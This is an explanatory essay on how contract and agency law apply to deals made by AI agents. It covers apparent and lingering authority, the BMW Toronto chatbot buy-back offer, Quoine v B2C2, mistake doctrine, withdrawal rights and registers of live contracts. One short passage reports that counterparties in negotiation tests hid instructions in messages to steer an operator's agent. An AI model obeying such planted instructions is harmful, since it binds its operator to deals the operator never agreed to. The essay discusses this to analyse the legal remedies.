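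Article 7 also provides that an unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to defeat attribution. The food company could therefore not avoid attribution merely because it expected to receive 1,000 boxes a month. It might still argue mistake or rely on the Model Law's optional Article 8 about unexpected actions, which the next section covers. Attribution only identifies the person behind an action, and the Guide makes clear that Article 7 does not displace the law of agency, so the questions about authority remain.

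No country appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) status overview of 1 September 2026 has no column for it, so the lack of recorded enactments does not prove that there are none. The nearest recent statute is the Parliament of Mauritius' *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), which became law in May but will come into force only when the government proclaims a date. It recognises contracts made by automated systems, but it takes its wording from a 2005 UN convention and adds no counterpart to Article 7. By comparison, UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. For now, Article 7 is most useful as a clause that two companies can write into their own framework agreement.

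### Authority, and what the counterparty could see

An agent has actual authority to do what its principal, the person it acts for, has told it to do, and implied authority to do whatever it reasonably understands the task to need. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent told to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent may choose the courier, because nobody specified one, but it has no authority to spend $150. A human agent might have to pay the extra $50, but software has no money of its own, so the loss must fall on the operator or the counterparty.

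Apparent authority is an agent's power to bind its principal based on what the principal led the counterparty to believe, regardless of the principal's private instructions. If a company gives its agent a company e-mail address and the title "leasing manager", and has honoured the last two leases the agent signed, a landlord can reasonably assume that the agent may sign an ordinary lease. Baker McKenzie suggests looking at the permissions, credentials and system access the company gave the agent, and how the company presented the agent's authority to others.

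The fourth question matters because the landlord's belief has to be reasonable. If the company has told the landlord about a limit, the landlord cannot rely on a lease that exceeds it. An unusual deal can also make the other party's belief unreasonable. If a leasing manager offers to sell the company's head office, the buyer should check with someone more senior.

An operator that withdraws an agent's authority in private may therefore still be bound by contracts the agent signs afterwards. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, provides that the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. Lawyers often call this lingering authority.

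In the English case *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the owner of a jeweller's shop employed his nephew as manager and regularly paid for jewellery that the nephew ordered from a supplier. The nephew left the job, ordered more jewellery in his uncle's name and disappeared with it. The uncle had to pay because he had never told the supplier that his nephew had left.

An AI agent can put its operator in the uncle's position without any dishonesty. An operator might tell its agent to stop signing leases and assume that it has, while the agent keeps signing them or a second copy of it is still running. In Liu's negotiation tests, agents sometimes made deals that met a limit their owner had already replaced but not the new one. A landlord who had dealt with the agent before and had not been told of the change would have a good claim against the operator. The operator can prevent such claims by notifying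 its counterparties, and the section on winding down contracts explains how.

Replacing the model does not keep the operator from being bound if the new agent writes from the same account. The counterparty sees the same correspondent and can rely on what the operator allowed the old agent to do.

### Does agency law fit software?

An AI agent is not an agent in law, because legal agency is a relationship between two persons in which one consents to act for the other and under the other's control. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. Riedl and Desai add that the law disciplines human agents by making them pay for misconduct, which does not work on software.

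Whether the software counts as an "agent" or a "tool" can affect who wins. A human agent cannot create authority by claiming it, because apparent authority must come from something the principal said or did. If the software is a tool, however, all its messages are the operator's own, including one that reads "I am authorised to sign for three years". The tool view would therefore bind operators more often.

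*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) makes the best-known case for holding the people behind an AI system responsible. Many legal rules depend on what a person intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no intentions, so these rules could leave a gap whenever somebody hands a task to a program. They would judge the program's behaviour by objective standards and hold the people and companies that design and deploy it responsible, much as an employer answers for an employee. In their view, replacing a person with a program should not reduce the care anyone owes.

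The argument's main examples are defamation and copyright infringement, where the victim never chose to deal with the AI system. A contract's counterparty chose to deal with the agent and could have asked about its limits, so the argument needs some adjustment for contracts. It still has force there because the operator chose the agent. The counterparty also cannot recover compensation from software, whereas a person who falsely claims authority to sign for another can be liable for the counterparty's loss.

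Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts could apply agency rules to software without making it a legal person. The operator would be bound by contracts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and a counterparty who should have realised that the agent was exceeding its authority would bear the loss. This gives operators a reason to publish their agents' limits and counterparties a reason to read them. The drawback is that these rules were designed for people, who can consent, owe loyalty and pay damages.

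The two approaches often lead to the same result. A counterparty that knows the operator does not intend the deal will struggle to enforce it under either. The approaches differ mainly when the counterparty did not know about a limit but had good reason to ask. Agency law then gives the operator a better defence, and it seems the fairer rule, since the counterparty could have prevented the loss by asking.

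Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, doubt that existing law is adequate. They describe a "legal attribution gap", in which technical systems can prove that an agent had permission to use an account, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose a register that links each agent to an identified legal person. The gap may well arise when agents from several companies work together, or when nobody knows who runs an agent, but it is much smaller when a company's agent signs a lease in the company's name.

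### A 36-month lease and a 12-month limit

Suppose a retailer instructs its agent to rent a shop for no more than 12 months, and the agent signs for 36 months at €2,000 a month. The total rent is €72,000, of which €48,000 is for the two years beyond the limit. There is clearly an agreement, and the signature came from the retailer's account, so the dispute is about authority. Whether the retailer is bound depends largely on what the landlord had seen.

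| Before the agent signed | Does the lease bind the retailer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer introduced the agent as its leasing manager and mentioned no limit | Probably, for all 36 months | Apparent authority |
| The retailer sent the landlord a mandate with the 12-month limit | Probably not | The landlord knew the limit |
| The retailer said nothing about the agent's role, and only the agent claimed that it could sign for three years | Uncertain | The claim counts if the agent is a tool, but not if agency rules apply |
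| The retailer secretly withdrew the agent's power to sign, after honouring an earlier lease with the same landlord | Probably, for all 36 months | Lingering authority |

Even if the lease does not bind the retailer at first, the retailer can become bound by ratifying it, which means adopting an unauthorised contract afterwards. Conduct can be enough. A retailer that learns about the 36-month term and then moves in or pays the rent may have ratified the lease. It cannot adopt the first 12 months and reject the rest, because ratification covers the whole contract. If it wants the shop for only a year, it should negotiate a new lease before it takes the keys.

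Rules about form may also matter. In England a lease of more than three years needs a deed, a formal document with witnessed signatures, but a lease of exactly 36 months that starts at once at a market rent can be oral. California requires a signed document for a lease of more than one year, and if an agent signs it, the principal must have authorized the agent in a signed document too. A retailer whose only signed authority covered 12 months would have a strong argument in California that it was not bound, if the court treated the software as an agent. If the court treated the software as a tool, the retailer would count as having signed the lease itself.

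### The car dealer's chatbot

In June 2026 the press reported on a dispute at BMW Toronto, a car dealership. According to The Drive, a customer named Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell back a 2021 BMW X3 he had bought there in 2023. The car was already at the dealership for repairs. Someone called Quinn asked him about it by text and offered C$27,162.79.

Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that Quinn, a dealership's chatbot, made Giacomelli an offer equal to what he still owed on the car and booked an appointment to complete the deal. An employee then noticed the price and called to withdraw the offer, explaining that the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. Carscoops puts the error at C$7,000 and reports that Giacomelli had not known he was dealing with AI. The dealership honoured the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted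 it. No court considered the case, so it sets no precedent.

The dealership's best argument would have been that the two sides had not yet reached an agreement. It was free to withdraw an offer that Giacomelli had not yet accepted. If he accepted by text, or if booking the appointment amounted to acceptance, the employee called too late to withdraw it. But if the appointment was for a final inspection and signature, a court might have found that the two sides were still negotiating.

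Thompson (2026) reports in *Canada BMW dealership honors 'too good to be true' $27,162.79 deal* that Giacomelli asked for more and got the offer raised to C$28,000. Under the English rule in *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), which Canadian courts also apply, a counter-offer ends the original offer. So if there was a contract, it may have been for the higher price, in which case the dealership paid less than it had promised.

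The other questions favour the customer. UNCITRAL lists Ontario among the provinces that have adopted Canada's uniform electronic commerce statute, which allows a person and an electronic agent to form a contract. The dealership could hardly argue that Quinn acted for itself rather than for the dealership. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, and a British Columbia tribunal rejected it. But the tribunal awarded compensation for a careless statement and did not decide whether a chatbot's offer creates a contract.

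Quinn probably had apparent authority too. The dealership used it to reply to someone who wanted to sell a car and let it name a price, and a customer who believed he was texting an employee had little reason to question its authority. The price was about a third higher than the dealership apparently meant to pay. That is a large error, but it probably didn't warn the customer that something was wrong, because private sellers rarely know a dealer's valuation. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, thought the offer was reasonable. The dealership could have put itself in a much stronger position by adding a line to the text message saying that a manager had to confirm any price.

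### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The rule is in section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). Its definition of AI is broad enough to include language-model agents, and it covers an operator that merely uses a system as well as the company that built it.

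The section does not make the defendant liable. The plaintiff still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. An operator could therefore argue that a developer's defective update was partly to blame.

It is unclear how far the section applies to contract disputes. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, gives the example of AI that coaxed children into self-harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee began its analysis of the bill with the state's general rule on negligence. But the text refers to "harm" without excluding financial loss, so a supplier whose customer refuses to honour an agent's order could argue that its lost profit counts.

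Even if a court agreed, the section would add little to the supplier's case, since a claim for breach of contract does not normally depend on fault. The section contains no rule on when a contract forms or when an agent has authority. It also restricts only defendants, so as written it would not apply to an operator that sues first for a ruling that it is not bound. In the lease example, if the landlord sued a Californian retailer for the rent, the retailer could still show that the landlord had read the 12-month limit, but it could not defend itself merely by saying that the agent chose 36 months on its own.

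## Getting a contract set aside

An operator whose agent has bound it to a contract may still be able to have the contract set aside. Some defects in how a contract was made make it void, meaning it never legally existed. Others make it voidable, meaning it stays in force until the party with the complaint rescinds (cancels) it. That party can lose the right to rescind by waiting too long after learning of the problem, by carrying on with the contract, or because an innocent third party has since bought the property transferred under it. An operator that finds a bad contract should therefore object in writing at once, before it uses the goods or pays the next instalment.

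### When only one side makes a mistake

The operator will usually complain that its agent made a mistake the counterparty did not share, which lawyers call a unilateral mistake. In England and Singapore, this makes a contract void only if the mistake concerns a term, such as the price, and the counterparty knew about it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The trade priced skins by the piece, so the buyer must have noticed the mistake, and the sellers did not have to deliver.

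The same rule protects a seller whose website accepts orders automatically. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore website offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The buyers lost because the court found they knew the price was wrong.

One party's mistake about anything other than the terms is not grounds for setting a contract aside, even if the counterparty notices it and keeps quiet. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a Statoil employee settled a claim over a delayed ship for the wrong amount because he had the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other side noticed the error and did not mention it, but the English High Court upheld the settlement because the date was not one of its terms. An agent that misreads a sales forecast and orders too much stock makes the same kind of mistake, because the order still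 contains the terms it meant to send.

Getting a contract set aside is somewhat easier under American law. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood apply the rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* to shopping agents. A party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake hurts it materially, and it does not bear the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or else enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair.

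Operators will find the condition about risk the hardest to meet. Courts can place the risk on a party that knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. An operator that lets an agent with a known error rate sign contracts without review could be such a party. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether customers take on this risk simply by using an agent.

German law lets a party rescind a contract if it made a mistake in expressing what it wanted, even if the other side had no reason to suspect one. The party must act without undue delay and compensate the other side for losses from relying on the contract. In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a seller rescind after faulty software had changed a laptop's price on its website from €2,650 to €245.

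If a German court treated the misplaced digit in the packaging order as a slip of this kind, a supplier that had spent nothing and turned away no other customer by 4 March would receive nothing, instead of its €24,000 profit. But German courts do not usually apply the rule to errors in the reasoning behind a price, so the result could depend on whether the agent miscopied a correct figure or calculated the wrong one.

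In all these countries except Germany, the operator's best evidence is usually what the counterparty could see, such as earlier orders, price lists and market quotations. A supplier that had delivered 1,000 boxes a month for two years would have reason to query an order for 10,000, while a new supplier would not. English law sets no special deadline for arguing that a contract is void. American and German courts expect a party that wants to rescind to say so promptly once it knows the facts.

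### The failure at Quoine

These rules are harder to apply when software acts for both sides, because the people involved may not learn of the contract until after it is made. The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a platform on which customers traded cryptocurrencies with each other. To make sure they could always find someone to trade with, Quoine placed orders of its own, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. Its chief technical officer estimated that it accounted for about 98% of such trading on the platform. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to exchange Ether for Bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out.

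Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed Ether from Quoine. The platform continually checked whether they could repay by calculating the cost of buying the Ether back at the prices then on offer. By 19 April so few orders remained that the two customers failed the check, and the platform automatically began buying Ether for them at the best available price, without asking them.

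The best remaining price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software based its prices on the 20 best orders on the platform. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had added a fallback price to keep it running when there were too few orders. The fallback was 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, while the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

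At 6:15 the next morning Boonen e-mailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Pulsar was pressing Quoine to act, and later that day Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the payments without B2C2's consent. B2C2 sued.

### Why the reversal was a breach

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that this applied only to its customers, but the court found no such limit in the wording. It also declined to read an unwritten power to reverse abnormal trades into a contract that already ruled out reversal.

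Quoine also relied on a risk statement, posted on its website a month earlier, that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Quoine had not told customers that their terms had changed, and the statement looked like a general summary of risks. The court held that the statement had never become part of the contract. It would not have covered these trades anyway, because both systems had produced the prices and orders they were programmed to produce.

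Quoine's remaining argument was that the trades themselves were void for mistake. The trades were contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, so the mistake had to be the customers'. The judges assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on the customers' mistake, but rejected the argument by four to one. The customers had believed that the platform would work properly and that they would pay something close to the market price. The majority saw this as a belief about the circumstances of the trades, like the belief about the unloading date in *Statoil*. The platform had orders to buy at the best available price and carried them out.

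Quoine had therefore breached its contract with B2C2. The appeal did not deal with the amount of compensation. The trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to return the Bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much since the trades that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### The programmer's knowledge

The majority also considered what B2C2 had known, in case the customers' mistake did count. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. The majority reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer sets it to do, so the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. The court had to ask whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he acted to take advantage of that.

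A firm's knowledge of a mistake counts if the firm gains it at any time from the writing of the program until the contract forms. A firm that learns during this period that others are trading by mistake, and leaves its program running to profit from the mistake, cannot rely on its innocence when it wrote the code. Boonen's e-mail came too late to count because he sent it after the contracts had formed.

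The evidence about the design favoured Boonen. He first set the fallback price very high, then cut it to 50 Bitcoin and finally to 10. He thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered what might happen to customers with loans. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The trial judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority accepted this.

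An operator will seldom be able to meet this test, because it has to prove what someone at another company was thinking when they wrote code, perhaps years earlier. The best evidence would be the other company's design notes, version history and internal messages, which an operator normally sees only after suing.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court who sat on the case, agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term. He would still have set the trades aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules that Singapore courts also apply to mistakes. Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Any such trader would have seen that a major error had caused the prices, as Boonen did the next morning.

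The majority thought it artificial to imagine people reviewing trades that both sides had chosen to make without review. Mance thought it more artificial to ask whether Boonen had foreseen that only a mistake could trigger his fallback price. He accepted that better contract terms could have prevented the dispute, but pointed out that this is true of many cases where courts give relief. He did not think Quoine's carelessness justified a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars for B2C2.

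Mance's approach depends on nobody else having relied on the trades. B2C2's software had sold slightly under a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the payments, though nobody argued that those sales should prevent a reversal. An operator hoping to use his reasoning in a fast market would need to act within hours.

His view seems to give the fairer result on these facts, and it would rarely upset an honest trader's plans, since few people plan on a price 250 times the market rate. But it is a dissent, so an operator in Singapore would probably lose on similar facts.

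### When no programmer foresaw the terms

The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to a language-model agent, because no programmer chooses the terms it offers and the same prompt can produce different offers on different days. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop once courts had to deal with systems that might be said to have minds of their own.

Much of the difficulty disappears if the counterparty is a person. The legal test is what the counterparty knew about the operator's mistake, and a court can question a landlord or a sales manager about this in the usual way. The test does not depend on whether anyone foresaw what the operator's agent would offer.

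If the counterparty also uses a language-model agent, it is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine. The company that trained the model knows nothing about the deal, and the person who deployed the agent may have told it only to get the best price. On a strict reading of the majority's test, nobody knew of the mistake, so the contract stands even if its terms are absurd.

That would change if a firm had instructed its agent to look for pricing errors and accept them quickly, because the instruction would be written evidence of the firm's intention. The majority's test also covers whoever runs the program, so it would apply to employees who notice that their agent is accepting other people's mistaken offers and let it continue.

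A harder case arises if the counterparty's agent writes in its log that a price looks like a typing error and then accepts it. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but no court appears to have decided whether a company also knows what its software logs. If the agent is only a tool, the log entry resembles the 97 e-mails that Knight Capital's staff did not read. A court could still find that the company should have known about the error.

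UNCITRAL considered a rule for such cases while drafting its Model Law. Under that rule, judges would have inferred a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party used it. The drafters left the rule out because national laws vary too much, so judges must decide case by case.

Mance's test would be simpler to apply to language models, because it does not depend on what anyone foresaw. Under any of these tests, an operator should save the messages and the market prices from the time of the deal. A language model may not give the same answer twice, so a court can't rely on rerunning it to see what it did, as it could with a deterministic program.

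### Article 8 of the Model Law

UNCITRAL did include an optional rule on unexpected actions, Article 8, for countries that want one. The counterparty cannot rely on an automated system's action if both of these conditions hold:

- the operator could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the operator did not expect it.

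Under the official guide to the Model Law, a business generally bears the risk of what its system produces, and Article 8 is a limited exception. A court would judge the operator's expectations objectively, as of the time of the action, based on the type of deal, the customs of the trade and perhaps the information the operator had about the system. The article covers programming faults, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. It can remove a single term, so an operator might keep a lease but escape an absurd penalty clause that its agent proposed.

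The article sets no time limit and does not say who must prove what. Its central idea, the "unexpected outcome", also has no uniform definition, according to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft. A broad definition covers any serious malfunction or error, while the narrowest covers only surprises that come from a system's capacity to learn. They suggest that businesses agree on their own definition, which is a matter for the contract's exit terms.

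Article 8 might not have helped Quoine. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, which would satisfy the first condition. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, and the article does not specify when the counterparty must have the required knowledge. The parties' own agreement also overrides the article, so B2C2 could have cited the clause that made filled orders irreversible.

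### An absurd rent and an unwise term

Suppose a retailer lets its agent rent a shop on any terms the agent judges suitable, so nobody can dispute the agent's authority. A landlord advertises a shop at €2,000 a month. In one case, the agent offers €200,000 a month and the landlord accepts. In another, the agent signs for 36 months at the advertised rent, although a 12-month lease would have been wiser for the retailer.

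| Test | €200,000 a month | 36 months at €2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| English mistake rules, when the landlord reads the offer | Void, because the landlord knows that the figure is wrong | Binding |
| The majority's test in *Quoine*, when the landlord's software accepts | Probably binding, unless someone meant the software to exploit errors | Binding |
| Lord Mance's test, when the landlord's software accepts | Voidable, because any landlord would see the error | Binding |
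| Article 8 | The landlord probably cannot rely on the offer, at least if a person read it | The landlord can rely on the lease |

The 36-month lease stays in force under every test because nothing about it looks wrong to the landlord. Three years is an ordinary length for a shop lease, and the agent meant to agree to it. The retailer left the length to the agent, so it would also struggle to show that it could not have expected such a term. Its complaint is that the agent misjudged its needs, and courts do not set aside a business's contract for bad judgement.

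The answer might change if the retailer had told the landlord that it needed the shop for only one summer. The landlord would then have reason to suspect that the retailer did not expect a three-year lease, and Article 8 could apply. English law might still uphold the lease, because it allows a party to keep quiet about the other side's bad bargain unless that party knows the other side is mistaken about the terms themselves.

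Most real errors, like the BMW Toronto chatbot's offer, fall between these extremes.

### When the counterparty tricked the agent

An operator has a better case if the counterparty caused the mistake. A contract is generally voidable if one side obtained it through a false statement of fact. In Liu's negotiation tests, some opponents went further and hid instructions in their messages. Courts have rarely had to decide whether someone can defraud a person through that person's software. Even if a court doubted it, a counterparty that hides instructions in a message knows that the operator has not agreed to the result, so it could hardly claim to have relied on the deal in good faith.

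The operator needs the complete message, including any text a human reader would not see, and it should rescind as soon as it discovers the trick. But if a customer talks an agent into a large discount without lying, the contract is probably binding.

### Correcting an online error in the United States

Section 10 of UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions, gives individuals a right to undo some errors. The section, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The standard example is a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page.

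The individual must notify the other side promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. The relevant evidence is the order process and the date of the notice. A shopper who meets these conditions will usually get the contract set aside, but most shops avoid the problem by showing a confirmation page.

Commentators have suggested that the section also helps people whose own agents make mistakes. Stern and Greenwood describe an assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that the customer can reverse the purchase if the assistant offered no way to prevent or correct the error, and that the assistant's provider cannot exclude this right by contract. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view and advises providers to add confirmation prompts and purchase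 limits.

The wording makes this reading difficult because the customer who asked for one mug made no error, and the assistant was acting for the customer, not for "another person". The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* and the Californian text published by FindLaw also use the phrase "another person". The Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error* refers instead to the electronic agent of "a person", which weakens the second objection, but it still requires the individual to have made the error.

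The official comments to UETA limit the right to set aside a mistaken order to errors by individuals, and leave errors by electronic agents to other rules, including the general law of mistake. A customer could still argue that the assistant is only a tool, so its error in dealing with the shop's website is the customer's own. The right would then depend on whether the shop, rather than the assistant, offered a chance to correct the order. The comments' narrower reading is safer to plan on, though the question is largely untested in court.

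Maryland's statute on contracts for software and digital information, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, gives consumers a further defence. It covers an unintended message that a consumer created with a computer system, if there was no reasonable way to catch the error. The wording does not require the system to belong to the other party, so a consumer whose own assistant made the error has more scope to rely on the defence. The consumer must notify the other party promptly.

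A company cannot use the individual's right under section 10, but another part of the section may help it. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The official comments give the example of a buyer whose own computer system turns an order for 100 items into one for 1,000. The food company could have used this rule if its supplier had agreed to query unusually large orders and then failed to do so.

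### Withdrawal rights in the European Union

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys at a distance, for example online, can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, so consumers often don't need to argue that there was a mistake. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. If the trader doesn't tell the consumer about this right, the consumer has up to 12 more months to withdraw. Since June 2026, traders have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites.

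The consumer only has to prove the date and the notice, and will normally succeed. The main obstacles are the exceptions, which include custom-made goods, hotel bookings for fixed dates and services that the trader has fully performed with the consumer's consent. The Directive does not cover housing rentals at all.

For services, the 14-day withdrawal period can end before the consumer knows there is a contract. If an assistant signs a two-year subscription on 1 March and the first charge appears on 31 March, the period has already ended. BEUC (2023), the European consumer organisation, proposed a separate cancellation button for long-term contracts, alongside the withdrawal button.

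Members of the European Law Institute, an independent research body, adopted model rules on AI assistants for consumers on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules are proposals for legislators and are not binding. The project first examined whether existing EU consumer law could cope with such assistants, and its interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, includes the principle that consumer law applies to contracts made using them. Under that principle, a consumer whose assistant orders the wrong shoes has the same 14 days to withdraw from the contract as one who placed the order themselves.

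The model rules add a protection that is not limited to the 14-day withdrawal period. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. A consumer could use Article 22 to challenge a contract discovered after that period, but would have to show that the assistant had behaved unexpectedly, which withdrawal does not require. At the same event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this is fair to traders. Her concern has some merit because a trader normally cannot see what the consumer told the assistant to do.

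Businesses mostly have no right of withdrawal, because the Directive gives it to consumers, defined as people acting outside their trade or profession. The rationale is that companies can negotiate their own exit terms and their suppliers need to rely on orders. France, for example, makes a small exception for firms with up to five employees, but only for contracts outside their main activity that they sign face to face away from the seller's premises. An order that an agent places online would not qualify.

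If a Swedish household's assistant had signed the Stockholm café's three-year electricity contract online, the household could have withdrawn within the first two weeks and paid no more than the cost of the electricity it had used. A company that runs a café has no such withdrawal period unless its agent negotiated one.

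## Measuring what would remain after a correction

An operator that cannot get a contract set aside must either perform it or pay to leave it. An operator whose agent has signed hundreds of contracts should know before a fault appears what leaving them would cost, because notice deadlines keep passing while staff look for the paperwork.

### A register of commitments

Bank regulators have very little time to deal with this problem. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has until 5 p.m. on the next business day to decide whether to transfer the bank's derivatives and similar contracts to another institution. The FDIC's *Recordkeeping Requirements for Qualified Financial Contracts* (2017) therefore requires troubled banks to keep detailed records of these contracts in advance. Even a bank with 50 or fewer positions must have the data, though not necessarily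 in electronic form.

An operator listing the contracts its agent has signed can borrow most of the columns from an EU financial rule. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Instructions for completing the register of information* (2024) describe a register that EU financial firms must keep of their contracts with technology suppliers. The firm records each contract's permanent reference number, start date, and end or renewal date. For services that support important functions, it also records the notice period in calendar days, counted from the day the other side receives the notice. An order under a framework agreement must refer to that agreement.

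The entry below adapts these columns to a shop lease that an agent has signed. The rent is €6,000 a month for 36 months. The tenant may leave after 12 months if it gives six months' notice and pays a penalty of three months' rent.

| Column | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference and status | L-014, signed |
| Counterparty | The landlord, with the address for notices |
| Start and end | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 |
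| Break and notice dates | Break on 31 December 2027; notice must arrive by 30 June 2027 |
| Renewal | None |
| Earliest free exit | 31 December 2029 |
| Exit cost by date | €78,000 at the end of February 2027; €54,000 at the end of June; €174,000 at the end of July if the tenant has not given notice |
| Signed by | Leasing agent, version 4.2 |
| Authority | Mandate of 1 December 2026 |
| Linked contracts | Electricity, insurance, bank loan |

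The register needs a status column because an open offer can become a contract after the operator has halted the agent. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes an airline whose agent books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. If a hotel's confirmation is late, the airline may not know whether it has a contract.

Eberhardt and Habiba's example also shows why chat logs make a poor register. A log can contain a price, a compliance check and an instruction to go ahead, but the check may have covered an earlier version of the offer. The record should link the exact terms the agent accepted to the agent's authority and to the money or stock reserved for the deal. Their paper is a design study, so it does not measure how much such records would save.

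After a fault, the operator has to identify which contracts the faulty version of the agent signed. Securities firms already keep a similar record. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, a rule in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires a firm whose algorithm decides on a trade to give the algorithm an identifier unique to its code or strategy, and never to reuse it. *Identification of person or computer algorithm within the crypto-asset service provider* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out a similar duty for crypto-asset firms. For a language-model agent, the version identifier should cover the model, the instructions and the tools, since a change to any of them can change what the agent agrees to.

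The column for linked contracts also has a precedent in banking. The FDIC requires large banks to record which positions each contract hedges and whether it has a cross-default clause, which lets a counterparty act on one contract because of a default on another. The shop's tenant has linked contracts too. Leaving the lease does not end the electricity contract, and a missed rent payment might put the tenant in default on its bank loan.

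Renewal dates are easy to overlook because the contract continues without anyone signing anything. Suppose an agent takes out a 12-month software subscription at €500 a month, which renews for another 12 months unless the operator gives 60 days' notice. If the operator gives notice on the last possible day, it still owes €1,000 for the remaining two months, but if it waits one more day, it owes €7,000.

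### Counting live contracts

Suppose an agent signs four purchase contracts a day and each lasts 90 days. Once it has worked for three months, about 360 contracts are live on any given day. This follows from Little's law, a theorem about queues that John Little proved in 1961:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of live contracts, *λ* is the average number signed per day, and *W* is their average length in days, so *L* = 4 × 90 = 360.

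Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a short proof. Take a period of *T* days that starts and ends with no live contracts, and suppose the agent signs *N* contracts during it. Plot the number of live contracts against time, and let *A* be the area under the line, measured in contract-days. The average number live is *A*/*T*, the signing rate is *N*/*T* and the average length is *A*/*N*. Multiplying the signing rate by the average length gives

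(*N*/*T*) × (*A*/*N*) = *A*/*T*,

which is the average number live. The proof works because each day that a contract is live adds one to that day's count and one day to the contract's length.

Little's law holds even when the agent signs contracts at an uneven rate. It also holds separately for each type of contract, so an operator can count leases separately from supply orders. But Little points out that the law measures what has happened and does not forecast. For example, an agent that started a month ago has only 120 live contracts, but will have 360 two months later even if nobody changes its settings.

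The usual mistake is to use the wrong signing rate. Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, recalls planning a wine cellar for about 1,000 bottles because he expected to drink 200 a year and keep each for five years. The cellar was too small because he underestimated how much he would drink. An operator that takes the signing rate from a cautious trial could make the same error.

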